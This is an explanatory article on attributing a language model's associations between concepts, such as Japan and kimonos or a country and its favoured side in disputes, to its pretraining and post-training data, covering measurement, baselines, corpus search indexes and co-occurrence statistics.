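# Attributing a language model's association between two concepts to its training data

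## What tracing an association to training data means

Tracing an association to training data means finding out which parts of a language model's training text led it to link one concept with another. The link between Japan and kimonos is a simple example. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave the model OLMo-7B sentence openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. My neighbor is probably wearing", and its completions included kimonos among other garments. The model learned this link from its training text, not from a rule written by a programmer, and an investigator may want to know which text it came from.

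A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that for current models contains trillions of tokens. At each step, the training procedure feeds the model a batch of passages and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The error on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so the error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The procedure then shifts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Training on a passage about a wedding in Tokyo that mentions a kimono therefore makes the model slightly more likely to produce "kimono" in similar contexts.

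Training on the large corpus, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers then train the base model on instructions, demonstrations or ratings until it behaves like a chat assistant. An association can arise at either stage. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and if they publish them, an investigator can look for the point at which the association first appeared.

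### Association and knowledge

A model associates one concept with another if it produces or chooses the first more often when the text mentions the second than it does under a stated baseline. Suppose a model gives "coffee" a probability of 6% after "Brazil is famous for its", and 0.5% on average when other countries take Brazil's place. Brazil raises the probability of coffee twelvefold over that average, but might hardly raise it compared with Colombia and Ethiopia alone, so the investigator has to state the baseline.

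Knowing that Brazil exports coffee takes more than this. A model with that knowledge should find it unlikely that Brazil imports most of its coffee, and should expect a frost in Brazil to push up coffee prices elsewhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, devised a test for the difference. They invented names of countries and cities, gave each country a capital and each capital a real animal to be famous for, so that no model could have met the facts before, and trained existing models further on plain statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten wordings for each fact. Then they computed two ratios:

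- Comparison ratio: the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of some other city after the same words.
- Negation ratio: the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

A model that knows the fact should score well above 1 on both. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on plain statements had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so they were about as likely to produce "Copperton" after "is not" as after "is". One of them, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3, answered every direct question about the invented facts correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of questions that required two facts together, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. After training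 on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly, the same model reached 92.5% on the two-fact questions, so it could combine facts. These were small training runs on made-up material, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may work better because a huge corpus presents common facts in many more variations.

An association can also be strong when the corresponding belief is false. OLMo-7B also described some Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models may name Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often near "Canada". Most of the text behind that mistake is probably accurate writing about a large Canadian city, so a search for passages that call Toronto the capital would miss it.

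### Three claims about the data

When someone remarks that a model got an association from its training data, the remark can mean any of the following:

- The data contain the association: passages that link the two concepts exist in the corpus.
- The data predict the association: across many pairs of concepts, the model's link tends to be stronger where the corpus links the pair more often.
- The data caused the association: the model would behave differently if developers had trained it without those passages.

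A search can establish that the training data contain an association. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data, several trillion tokens, within seconds. Announcing the tool in *Going beyond open data*, Liu (2025) wrote that it lets people inspect where models "may have learned" certain word sequences. The "may" is appropriate because almost any large collection of web pages has passages about Japan and kimonos, so finding a few reveals little about one particular model. Showing that a corpus lacks an association is harder than showing that it has one. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name is likely to miss passages that refer to "the Bills" or just "the team".

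An investigator needs figures for many pairs of concepts to show that the data predict an association, because one pair can't establish a correlation. Investigators usually count each pair's co-occurrences (appearances of both concepts within the same stretch of text, of a stated length), measure the model's association for that pair, and check whether the two rise together. Gottesman and colleagues found that their models answered about 66% of factual questions correctly when the subject and the answer co-occurred often in the corpus, compared with 7.4% of all the questions in the set. Such a correlation doesn't establish that the co-occurrences caused the association. For example, a country that often appears beside its national dress usually has more text of every kind about it, so the model could have formed the link from passages that the count left out.

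The causal claim is about how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data. The direct evidence for it comes from retraining the model on altered data and checking whether the association changes. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames the question similarly, asking how the model would change if its developers added a copy of one training example. It calls repeated retraining "prohibitively expensive" and instead uses influence functions, which estimate the answer from an already trained model.

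Whether a causal claim is true also depends on which passages it covers. If a corpus has thousands of passages about kimonos in Japan, deleting one will hardly change the model. Deleting all of them might remove the association between kimonos and Japan, or the model might still learn it from passages about silk robes and Kyoto tea houses that never use the word "Japan". We can't tell which would happen from search results and passage counts alone.

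Researchers do not always have the resources to test whether particular documents caused an association. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies broad misbehaviour that training on a narrow set of bad examples can trigger. It identifies pretraining documents that strongly activate the internal features behind this misbehaviour, but acknowledges that this does not establish that the documents helped create those features. The paper adds that testing this directly, by filtering out or adding such documents during training, would have required more computing power than the project had.

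### Why people ask

Bias is one common reason to trace an association. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes training datasets as often a driving cause of bias and discrimination in AI systems. Li and colleagues started from the observation that models give thin, formulaic answers about cultures that their corpora seldom mention. An auditor who finds that a model links a nationality with crime will want to know whether removing some of the text would remove the link, and can learn this only from the causal claim.

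Correcting errors requires the same kind of evidence. In the Toronto case, deleting every false statement about Canada's capital might change nothing if the mistake comes from true sentences, and adding text about Ottawa might help more. Gottesman and colleagues hope that a better understanding of how models form knowledge in pretraining will give developers more control over it. Someone who only wants to check one answer needs less evidence, because a passage that supports or contradicts the answer is useful whether or not the model learned from it.

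Attribution can also mean crediting authors. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) defines data attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a work "was in some way used by the model to produce an output", and calls the problem "still largely unsolved". *Prototype Language Models* (2026) connects attribution with licensing and royalties as well as with audits. Paying authors would require estimating how much each work contributed. For an association like the one between Japan and kimonos, that estimate may be close to zero for every author, because so many have written about the subject that the model could have learned the association without any one of them.

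### The need for an open corpus

Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure some of its associations. Tracing them requires the training text, and a retraining test also requires the training code. Many companies release a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, but not its training data. *Olmo 3*, an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses the term "fully open" only for models whose training data, code and weights are all public. Stanford's Marin, Swiss AI's Apertus and Ai2's own models qualify.

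The model in the kimono study, OLMo-7B, belongs to Ai2's OLMo family (now spelled Olmo) and was trained on Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens. The Olmo 3 models, which Ai2 released in November 2025, have up to 32 billion parameters and come with the data and checkpoints from each training stage, so an investigator can search the post-training data too. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how the team used this access to trace the models' social reasoning to training data. The team found that dialogue-rich writing about social interactions had an outsized influence.

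Smaller models make retraining practical. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could run a retraining test. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Olmicro follows the pattern of Pythia, a suite released in 2023 by the research group EleutherAI, which became one of the most widely used for studying how models learn. Pythia is weak by today's standards, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

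LMEnt is smaller still, and more exact. Gottesman and colleagues trained its 12 models, each with at most 1 billion parameters, on 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Unlike most corpora, theirs has labels for the people, places and things that each passage mentions, including mentions by nickname or pronoun, and they can look up the training steps at which any of them appeared.

The developers of the strongest public models do not publish their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the text's size as more than 10 trillion tokens, describes it in broad categories and names a single dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, mentions "a proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Companies that release weights are not necessarily more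 open about data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found training data still opaque across the 13 companies it scored, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, ranked in the bottom half overall. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but nobody can use a summary to count how often "kimono" appears near "Japan". Orr finds the early disclosures vague, and adds that even a full list of contents would not explain why developers chose them.

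An investigator of a closed model can search a substitute corpus. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* searched an open corpus from the Olmo project, on the grounds that web crawls make up most of that corpus and very likely most of the hidden ones. It is unknown whether the retrieved documents were in the models' training data, so this kind of search can show that similar text is common on the web but cannot confirm that the training data contain the association. Results from open models also do not necessarily extend to closed ones. Li and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings hold outside the OLMo family.

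## Measuring the association and finding the training stage it came from

Before looking for the source of an association, an investigator has to measure how strong it is. One method is to have the model complete the same prompt many times and count how often the product comes up. The other is to read the probability the model assigns to the product's name.

### Sampling completions and reading probabilities

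Li and colleagues sampled 300 completions from OLMo-7B for each of 110 cultures, 100 each for prompts about "he", "she" and "my neighbor", and had a second model pick out the foods and garments. Sampling suits a first look because researchers don't have to guess in advance which items will appear.

Sampling completions can miss rare products. If a product has probability *p* of appearing in one completion, the probability that it appears in none of *n* completions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% product and 300 completions, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An investigator looking for one such product in each of 110 cultures should expect to miss about five. A product with a 0.1% chance per completion has a 74% chance of being missed. Estimates for common products are rough too. A garment with a true rate of 6% should appear about 18 times in 300 completions, but any count from 10 to 26 would be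 unsurprising.

The sampling settings also affect the measurement. At each step, Li and colleagues let the model choose only among the 50 most likely tokens, then narrowed these to the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Such limits keep the text coherent, but a garment whose first token ranks 51st will never appear, even in a million completions. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared four settings while measuring how OLMo models link 220 occupations with women and men. The base model gave similar results under all four, but the results for its post-trained versions depended on the setting.

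Reading probabilities avoids these problems, because running the prompt once gives an exact figure, even for a product with a one-in-a-million chance. But the investigator has to name the products beforehand and needs access to the probabilities, which makers of closed chatbots often withhold. With an open model, it makes sense to sample first to find candidates and then read their probabilities.

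### Choosing a baseline

A simple measure of association strength builds in the baseline by subtracting what the model does for other countries:

strength = log P(product | prompt naming this country) − average of log P(product | prompt naming another country)

The average covers all the other countries in the test. A strength of 0 means naming this country makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a strength of 1 means the product is about 2.7 times as likely as under the baseline.

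Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next word after "My neighbor is probably wearing a" (the figures are invented):

| Neighbour's country | shirt | kimono |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8% | 2% |
| Korea | 8% | 0.5% |
| Brazil | 9% | 0.005% |
| France | 8% | 0.005% |
| Kenya | 7% | 0.005% |

For the Japanese neighbour, the formula gives "kimono" a strength of 4.84, which means the word is about 126 times as likely as under the baseline. It gives "shirt" a strength of almost exactly 0. Because "shirt" is still four times as likely as "kimono" in that row, someone who looked only at the row would conclude that the model mainly associates Japan with shirts.

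"Kimono" is only four times as likely for Japan as for Korea alone. The figure also depends on how the investigator averages the probabilities. Averaging their logarithms keeps one high value, here Korea's, from dominating the baseline. With an ordinary average of the four probabilities, "kimono" would be about 16 times as likely for Japan. Either method is defensible, but results from one aren't comparable with results from the other.

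Sometimes the baseline has to include coincidental matches. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages without naming a country, and counted how often the models gave the American answer in languages other than English. A model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be giving the American age or the Indonesian one, since they are the same. The correct local answer matched the American one 26% of the time. The models gave the American answer 50% of the time, 24 percentage points above that baseline.

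Another approach is to keep the country and change the trait the sentence links it to. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. This works well for stereotypes with an obvious opposite. But "lazy" is a more common word than "diligent", so a model might give it a higher probability for every country. Running the same pair with other countries would show whether it does.

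### Tokens, answer order, wording and language

Many names take more than one token. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so their logarithms add up. If a model splits "kimchi" into "kim" and "chi", then

log P(kimchi) = log P(kim) + log P(chi | kim)

An investigator who read only the first token would also count "kimbap", another Korean dish. Long names also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. This has little effect on the formula for association strength, where the same name appears on both sides of the minus sign, but it can distort a comparison between two products, so Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes.

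The same answer can also begin with different tokens. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether models side with one country against another by having them answer A or B. Some models have separate tokens for "A" alone, "A" after a space and "A" after a bracket, so they added up the probabilities of all the variants. For two chat models, they also supplied the first token of the answer themselves, because GLM 4 began every answer with a line break and Yi 1.5 often began with an opening bracket. They then read the probabilities of A and B after that token.

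The correction changed the conclusion for Yi. Bladon and Bent score models in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country. Yi's base model scored −0.47 on favouring China. Without the correction, its chat version scored −0.22, suggesting that post-training had moved it towards China. With the correction, the chat version scored −0.72, suggesting a move away from China.

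Models may also prefer a particular answer letter. When Bladon and Bent let the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 explain itself before answering, it tended to choose B whichever country B stood for. Its chosen letters suggested no preference between countries, but the letter probabilities still favoured China. Asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the letter preference. If an investigator records only the chosen letters, a strong letter preference can hide an association altogether. Yahia and colleagues found that two OLMo 2 models had strong letter preferences that lasted through post-training, and suggest that this may be why the models seemed almost unbiased on a multiple-choice test. The same models showed bias in the probabilities they assigned to whole sentences.

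One wording of a prompt is rarely enough, because a small addition can greatly change a model's answers. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models a British and an American view of the same historical event and asked which was correct. When they added labels saying which country each view came from, the share of cases in which the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 called both views equally correct rose from 9% to 73%. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used 72 versions of each of 239 political statements and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement.

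The language of a prompt can affect the result as much as its wording, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In Bladon and Bent's test, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China more in English (+2.91) than in Chinese (+1.92) or French (about +0.9). A measurement in one language therefore supports a claim about that language only.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

An investigator needs to test the base model as well as the chat model to find which training stage an association came from. If the base model shows the association, the pretraining corpus is the first place to look. If only the chat model shows it, the post-training data is the better place to look, although the base model may have had the association in a form the test could not detect.

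Published checkpoints can narrow the search further. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Olmo 3 models before and after each of three post-training steps: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse responses, and training that rewards answers a program can check. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference for harmless options did not change after supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply after direct preference optimisation. A related model built for long reasoning went through the same steps without acquiring the preference. The response pairs for the Instruct model compared chat answers, whereas those for the reasoning model compared good and bad reasoning, so the pairs of chat answers are the most likely source of the preference.

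A base model and a chat model are hard to test in exactly the same way, because a base model may not answer a question. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished statements and the chat versions questions, so part of the difference they measured may come from the prompts. Mor-Lan and colleagues instead put the same three solved examples, on neutral subjects such as arithmetic, before every question for both kinds of model.

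With this shared prompt, the chat versions gave American answers more often than their base models did. They also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). When someone asks in Korean for their country's international dialling code, a chat model may give the Korean code and then add the American one. That counts as an American answer, but it may reflect a tendency to list alternatives more than a stronger link to the United States. The number of answers per reply is therefore worth recording alongside the association.

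### Bladon and Bent's seven model pairs

Bladon and Bent compared base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, three Western and four Chinese. The test consisted of 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Bladon and Bent filled the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries, translated them into French and Chinese, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. They alternated which country was the aggressor and reversed the order of the countries.

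They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. If it names the same country both times, the wording or the position of the answers is probably responsible. Bladon and Bent's check for this, which they call a coherence filter, kept the 31 scenarios in which the preference reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Selecting scenarios by how consistently models respond could exaggerate the preferences, but changing the threshold made little difference. At 50%, the filter kept 75 scenarios and every effect had the same direction. At 90%, it kept 18 and the score of Qwen's chat version rose only from +2.91 to +3.05.

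The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China in English, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version's +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model and developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
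| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models, Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 4, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Loosely speaking, six of the seven models (all except Yi) therefore shifted towards their developer's side, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring its developer's country. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English.

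Qwen's preference persisted in further checks. Three other wordings of the question changed its size but not its direction, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it from +3.09 to +1.37. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen's chat version favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. No training passage describes a conflict involving Zhaodong, so the model must have generalised from other material. Searching the training data only for passages that praise China might therefore miss part of what produced the preference.

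The evidence about developers in general is weaker. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would fit the pattern, or at least six would go against it, in 16 out of 128 cases (*p* = 0.125). That is too high to rule out chance. A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, gives *p* = 0.032, but with only seven models, Qwen's very large shift strongly influences the result.

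Some of the individual scores are also doubtful. Bladon and Bent report what they call compliance, the total probability that a model gives to A and B together. It was at least 0.99 for six of the base models but 0.0004 for Mistral's, so that model's score is based on a tiny fraction of its possible output. Mistral's chat version disfavoured France in English but favoured it in French (+0.45), the clearest sign in the study that a developer's own language can bring out a preference for its country. The size of that change is uncertain, because the chat version was also far more likely to answer A or B in French (compliance of 0.60) than in English (0.09).

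The GLM base model had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened them, whereas it strengthened them in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" model had already been trained on some instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral.

A deeper problem with that claim is that a base model can put nearly all its probability on A and B without connecting the letters to the countries they stand for. It would then look neutral whatever it had learned about those countries. Bladon and Bent accept that their test may miss biases in base models, but they argue that Qwen is the strongest case for a post-training origin because the same test finds a preference in its chat version. Post-training could also have produced this result by teaching Qwen to connect the letters to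 the countries, exposing a preference it already had. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences in both versions would be a fairer test.

Qwen also gave different results on another test. When Salnikov and colleagues asked the 72-billion-parameter chat version to judge American and Chinese views of historical events, it chose the American view in 31% of cases and the Chinese view in 21%, and most often called them equally correct. This shows that a preference in invented conflicts may not carry over to real ones. It doesn't refute Bladon and Bent's result, because the model was ten times larger than theirs and the questions were about real history.

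The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* also overstates what the experiment showed. Post-training uses data too, and the experiment could not show which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether the developers intended them. If Qwen's preference arose in post-training, an investigator would still want to trace it to particular examples, but Alibaba has not published the post-training examples.

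### Associations that are already in the base model

Linking a country with a product is a different kind of association from favouring it in a dispute. A model can do the first with Japan and kimonos without doing the second, and post-training could change one association without changing the other. Li and colleagues found the kimono association in OLMo-7B, a base model, so it cannot have come from post-training.

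Stereotypes seem to form early as well. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints on sentence pairs about nationality, race, gender and other characteristics. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even in post-training. The overall pattern was similar across training runs with different random seeds, but results for some kinds of stereotype varied a lot.

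*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested which training stage cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) come from by swapping instruction data between models with different pretraining. Afterwards, models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of one base model with its chat version, because the experiment varies pretraining and finetuning separately.

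Political opinions fall in between. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction on eight policy issues at every stage they tested, but the base model's leanings were weaker and its answers less consistent. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 7B mention women more often across occupations, but stereotyped links between gender and particular jobs persisted. An overall average can therefore improve while an individual association remains, so it is worth testing the association itself at each stage.

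### How much cultural content each stage contains

For products, foods and customs, the make-up of the training data also points towards pretraining. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, a preprint from the AI company Cohere's research lab, used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. The tags marked whether a sample had cultural content, such as foods, holidays, customs or values, and which place it was about. Cultural content was far more common in the pretraining dataset than in three widely used post-training datasets:

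| Dataset | Use | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | instruction tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | training on preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | training for reasoning | 0.8% |

Much of the drop comes from the subjects that developers choose for post-training. About 42% of the tagged Dolci samples are mathematics, which seldom mentions culture. But the share of cultural content also fell within individual subjects. In the humanities and arts, the share was 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

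The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the post-training datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a culture than a short question is. They also sampled CulturaX almost evenly across languages, so their sample has a much smaller share of English than the corpora most models are trained on. The tags are also uncertain. In English, human annotators agreed only weakly on what counts as cultural (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed well on the place (0.90).

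Even if little of the post-training data is cultural, a few thousand examples late in training might strengthen or suppress an association. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites. They trained a small chat model further on only the culturally tagged part of an instruction dataset, and its score on a test of everyday knowledge about different cultures fell from 32.8% to 32.0%. This result, from one small model, gives no sign that more cultural post-training data of this kind adds such knowledge.

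The tags also help an investigator decide which part of a corpus to search. Among the cultural documents in Portuguese that Sahu and colleagues could link to a place, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. In English, the United States came first with 18%, followed by India with 8%. So if a model links Brazil with coffee much more strongly in Portuguese than in English, an investigator should search the Portuguese documents first.

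## Counting and retrieving the passages that mention both concepts

After measuring an association and narrowing down which training stage and language to search, an investigator can look for text that mentions both concepts. Counting these passages allows comparisons between countries or products. Retrieving them lets someone read them and check whether they really connect the two concepts. Both tasks need an index built in advance, because scanning several trillion tokens for every query would be far too slow.

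### Searching trillions of tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, presented a search engine of the same name that can count any exact phrase in a corpus of this size. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the seven-word text "coffee from Brazil and coffee from Kenya", the sorted list looks like this:

| Place in list | Position in text | Text from that position |
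|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and coffee from Kenya |
| 2 | 3 | Brazil and coffee from Kenya |
| 3 | 1 | coffee from Brazil and coffee from Kenya |
| 4 | 5 | coffee from Kenya |
| 5 | 2 | from Brazil and coffee from Kenya |
| 6 | 6 | from Kenya |
| 7 | 7 | Kenya |

All the rows where the text continues with "coffee from" are next to each other, in rows 3 and 4. To count the phrase, the program only needs to find the first and last rows of that block. It looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, discards the other half and repeats. A list with a trillion rows takes about 40 steps. The rows also give the positions of the matches, so the program can fetch the documents that contain them.

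The real index sorts tokens by numeric code instead of sorting words alphabetically, but the search works the same way. The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. Liu and colleagues built the index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had two tokens or a thousand. A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index of the raw characters, so the user doesn't need to consider how a tokeniser would split the search term.

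Brazil and coffee seldom appear in one fixed phrase. For such pairs, infini-gram finds the occurrences of each word separately and keeps those that are close enough together. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, its public web service by default uses only a sample of a term's occurrences if there are more than 50,000, and users can raise this limit only to 500,000. A query for two ordinary words, such as "birds AND oil", can therefore return zero even when matching passages exist.

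For example, suppose two words occur 10 million times each and a program keeps a random 50,000 occurrences of each, or one in 200. The program can find a given co-occurrence only if it kept both words, which has a one in 40,000 chance. If the corpus had 10,000 co-occurrences, the program would find none of them about three times out of four. A zero from the web service is therefore no evidence that the corpus lacks an association. infini-gram's *Python Package*, which runs on the user's own machine, has no fixed upper limit on the setting.

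The other common structure is an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages. To find documents that mention both Brazil and coffee, the program keeps those that appear on both words' lists. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) released WIMBD, a toolkit that combines such an index with programs for counting through whole corpora. They applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes.

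Duplicate documents affect every count. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, as were more than 60% of those in the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models. The Pile's creators had deliberately repeated some sources. These figures cover only documents with identical text, so including near-copies would raise them. The model trains on every copy that remains in its data, so a count of what the model saw should include duplicates. But 500 copies of one coffee advertisement are weak evidence that people in general link Brazil with coffee, so it makes sense to report the count both with and without duplicates.

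### How close together the words must be

A co-occurrence count also depends on the unit of text in which both words have to appear. Whole documents are the easiest unit to use with an inverted index, but their lengths vary widely. In the five trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues indexed, the average document has 857 tokens. The longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences, has 28 million. Almost any two well-known concepts co-occur in it, even if they are unrelated. Similarly, if a web shop that sells coffee lists every country on its order form, "coffee" co-occurs with all of them.

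Counting by sentence avoids most of these accidental pairs but misses real connections that span sentences, as in "Brazil had a wet spring. The coffee harvest suffered." A window of a fixed number of tokens is a compromise. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses one to judge whether a model's sentences are likely to be true, by counting how often the words of each sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. The method ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Brazil exports coffee" and "Brazil imports coffee" would get the same count. Every unit of co-occurrence has this limitation, and the remedy is to read a sample of the passages.

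Another option is the training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of tokens that a model processes at once. When a model learns to predict "coffee", it can use only the earlier tokens in the same sequence. A long document may be split across several sequences, so its mentions of Brazil and coffee may never appear in the same one. Many developers also join documents end to end before cutting them up, which can put the end of an article about Brazil and the start of one about coffee in the same sequence.

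In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether co-occurrences are counted by document or by training sequence. They reconstructed the exact sequences that OLMo models had trained on, about two trillion tokens, and searched them for some 10,000 names and terms. This took about a day on 900 processors. Compared with WIMBD's document counts, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.94, meaning that the counts by sequence were roughly 6% lower. Document counts are therefore a good substitute for the factual pairs they studied, such as countries and capitals. They could still be far off for a rare pair whose co-occurrences come mostly from a few very long documents.

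The narrowest measure counts exact continuations. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, uses infini-gram to calculate how often a given token follows a given phrase in the corpus. For the coffee example, the calculation would be

share = count("Brazil is famous for its coffee") / count("Brazil is famous for its")

This share is directly comparable with the model's probability for "coffee" after the same words. A model that gave every continuation a probability equal to its share in the corpus would have the lowest possible training error. But the measure works only for short prompts, because strings of 20 or more tokens rarely occur more than once, and a phrase that occurs once has a single continuation with a share of 100%.

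Izzo also examined which occurrences to count. During training, a model's context runs back to the start of the sequence, so a short phrase is the entire context only when a sequence begins with it. Counting only those cases would leave about one position in 2,049 for Pythia. The Pythia models' predictions were closer to the shares from the whole corpus than to those from the starts of sequences, partly because larger counts contain less random error. The models also matched the counts about equally well whether Izzo counted phrases one token or 1,024 tokens after the start of each sequence. An investigator can therefore count a phrase wherever it appears.

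### Raw counts, conditional probabilities and PMI

The same co-occurrence counts can link coffee more strongly to Brazil or to Colombia, depending on which statistic the investigator computes. In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, Brazil appears in 10,000, Colombia in 2,000 and coffee in 20,000. Coffee appears with Brazil in 1,500 documents and with Colombia in 800.

The raw count is simply the number of documents that mention both. Each pair also has two conditional probabilities, which divide this number by different totals:

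P(country | coffee) = documents with both / documents with coffee

P(coffee | country) = documents with both / documents with the country

The first answers the question of how many coffee documents mention Brazil, and the second of how many Brazil documents mention coffee. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the number of co-occurrences with the number to expect if the two words were independent:

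PMI = log₂ [ (documents with both × all documents) / (documents with the country × documents with coffee) ]

Coffee appears in 2% of all documents, so by chance it should appear in 200 of the 10,000 documents about Brazil. It appears in 1,500, which is 7.5 times as many, and log₂ 7.5 is about 2.9 bits. For Colombia, the expected number is 40 and the actual number is 800, or 20 times as many. Each additional bit means the words co-occur twice as often relative to chance.

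| Statistic | Brazil | Colombia | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1,500 | 800 | Brazil |
| P(country given coffee) | 0.075 | 0.04 | Brazil |
| P(coffee given country) | 0.15 | 0.40 | Colombia |
| PMI | 2.9 bits | 4.3 bits | Colombia |

Brazil has the higher raw count because people write more about Brazil in general, but a much larger share of the writing about Colombia is about coffee.

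Which statistic to use depends on the direction of the prompt. "Colombia is famous for its" gives the country and leaves the model to predict the product, so the matching statistic is P(coffee | country). If a model gives "coffee" a higher probability after this prompt than after the same prompt about Brazil, that agrees with the data. An investigator who looked only at raw counts would find nearly twice as many documents for Brazil and might wrongly conclude that the model's preference had no basis in the corpus. For "The country most famous for its coffee is", the model has to predict the country, so the right statistic is P(country | coffee), which is higher for Brazil.

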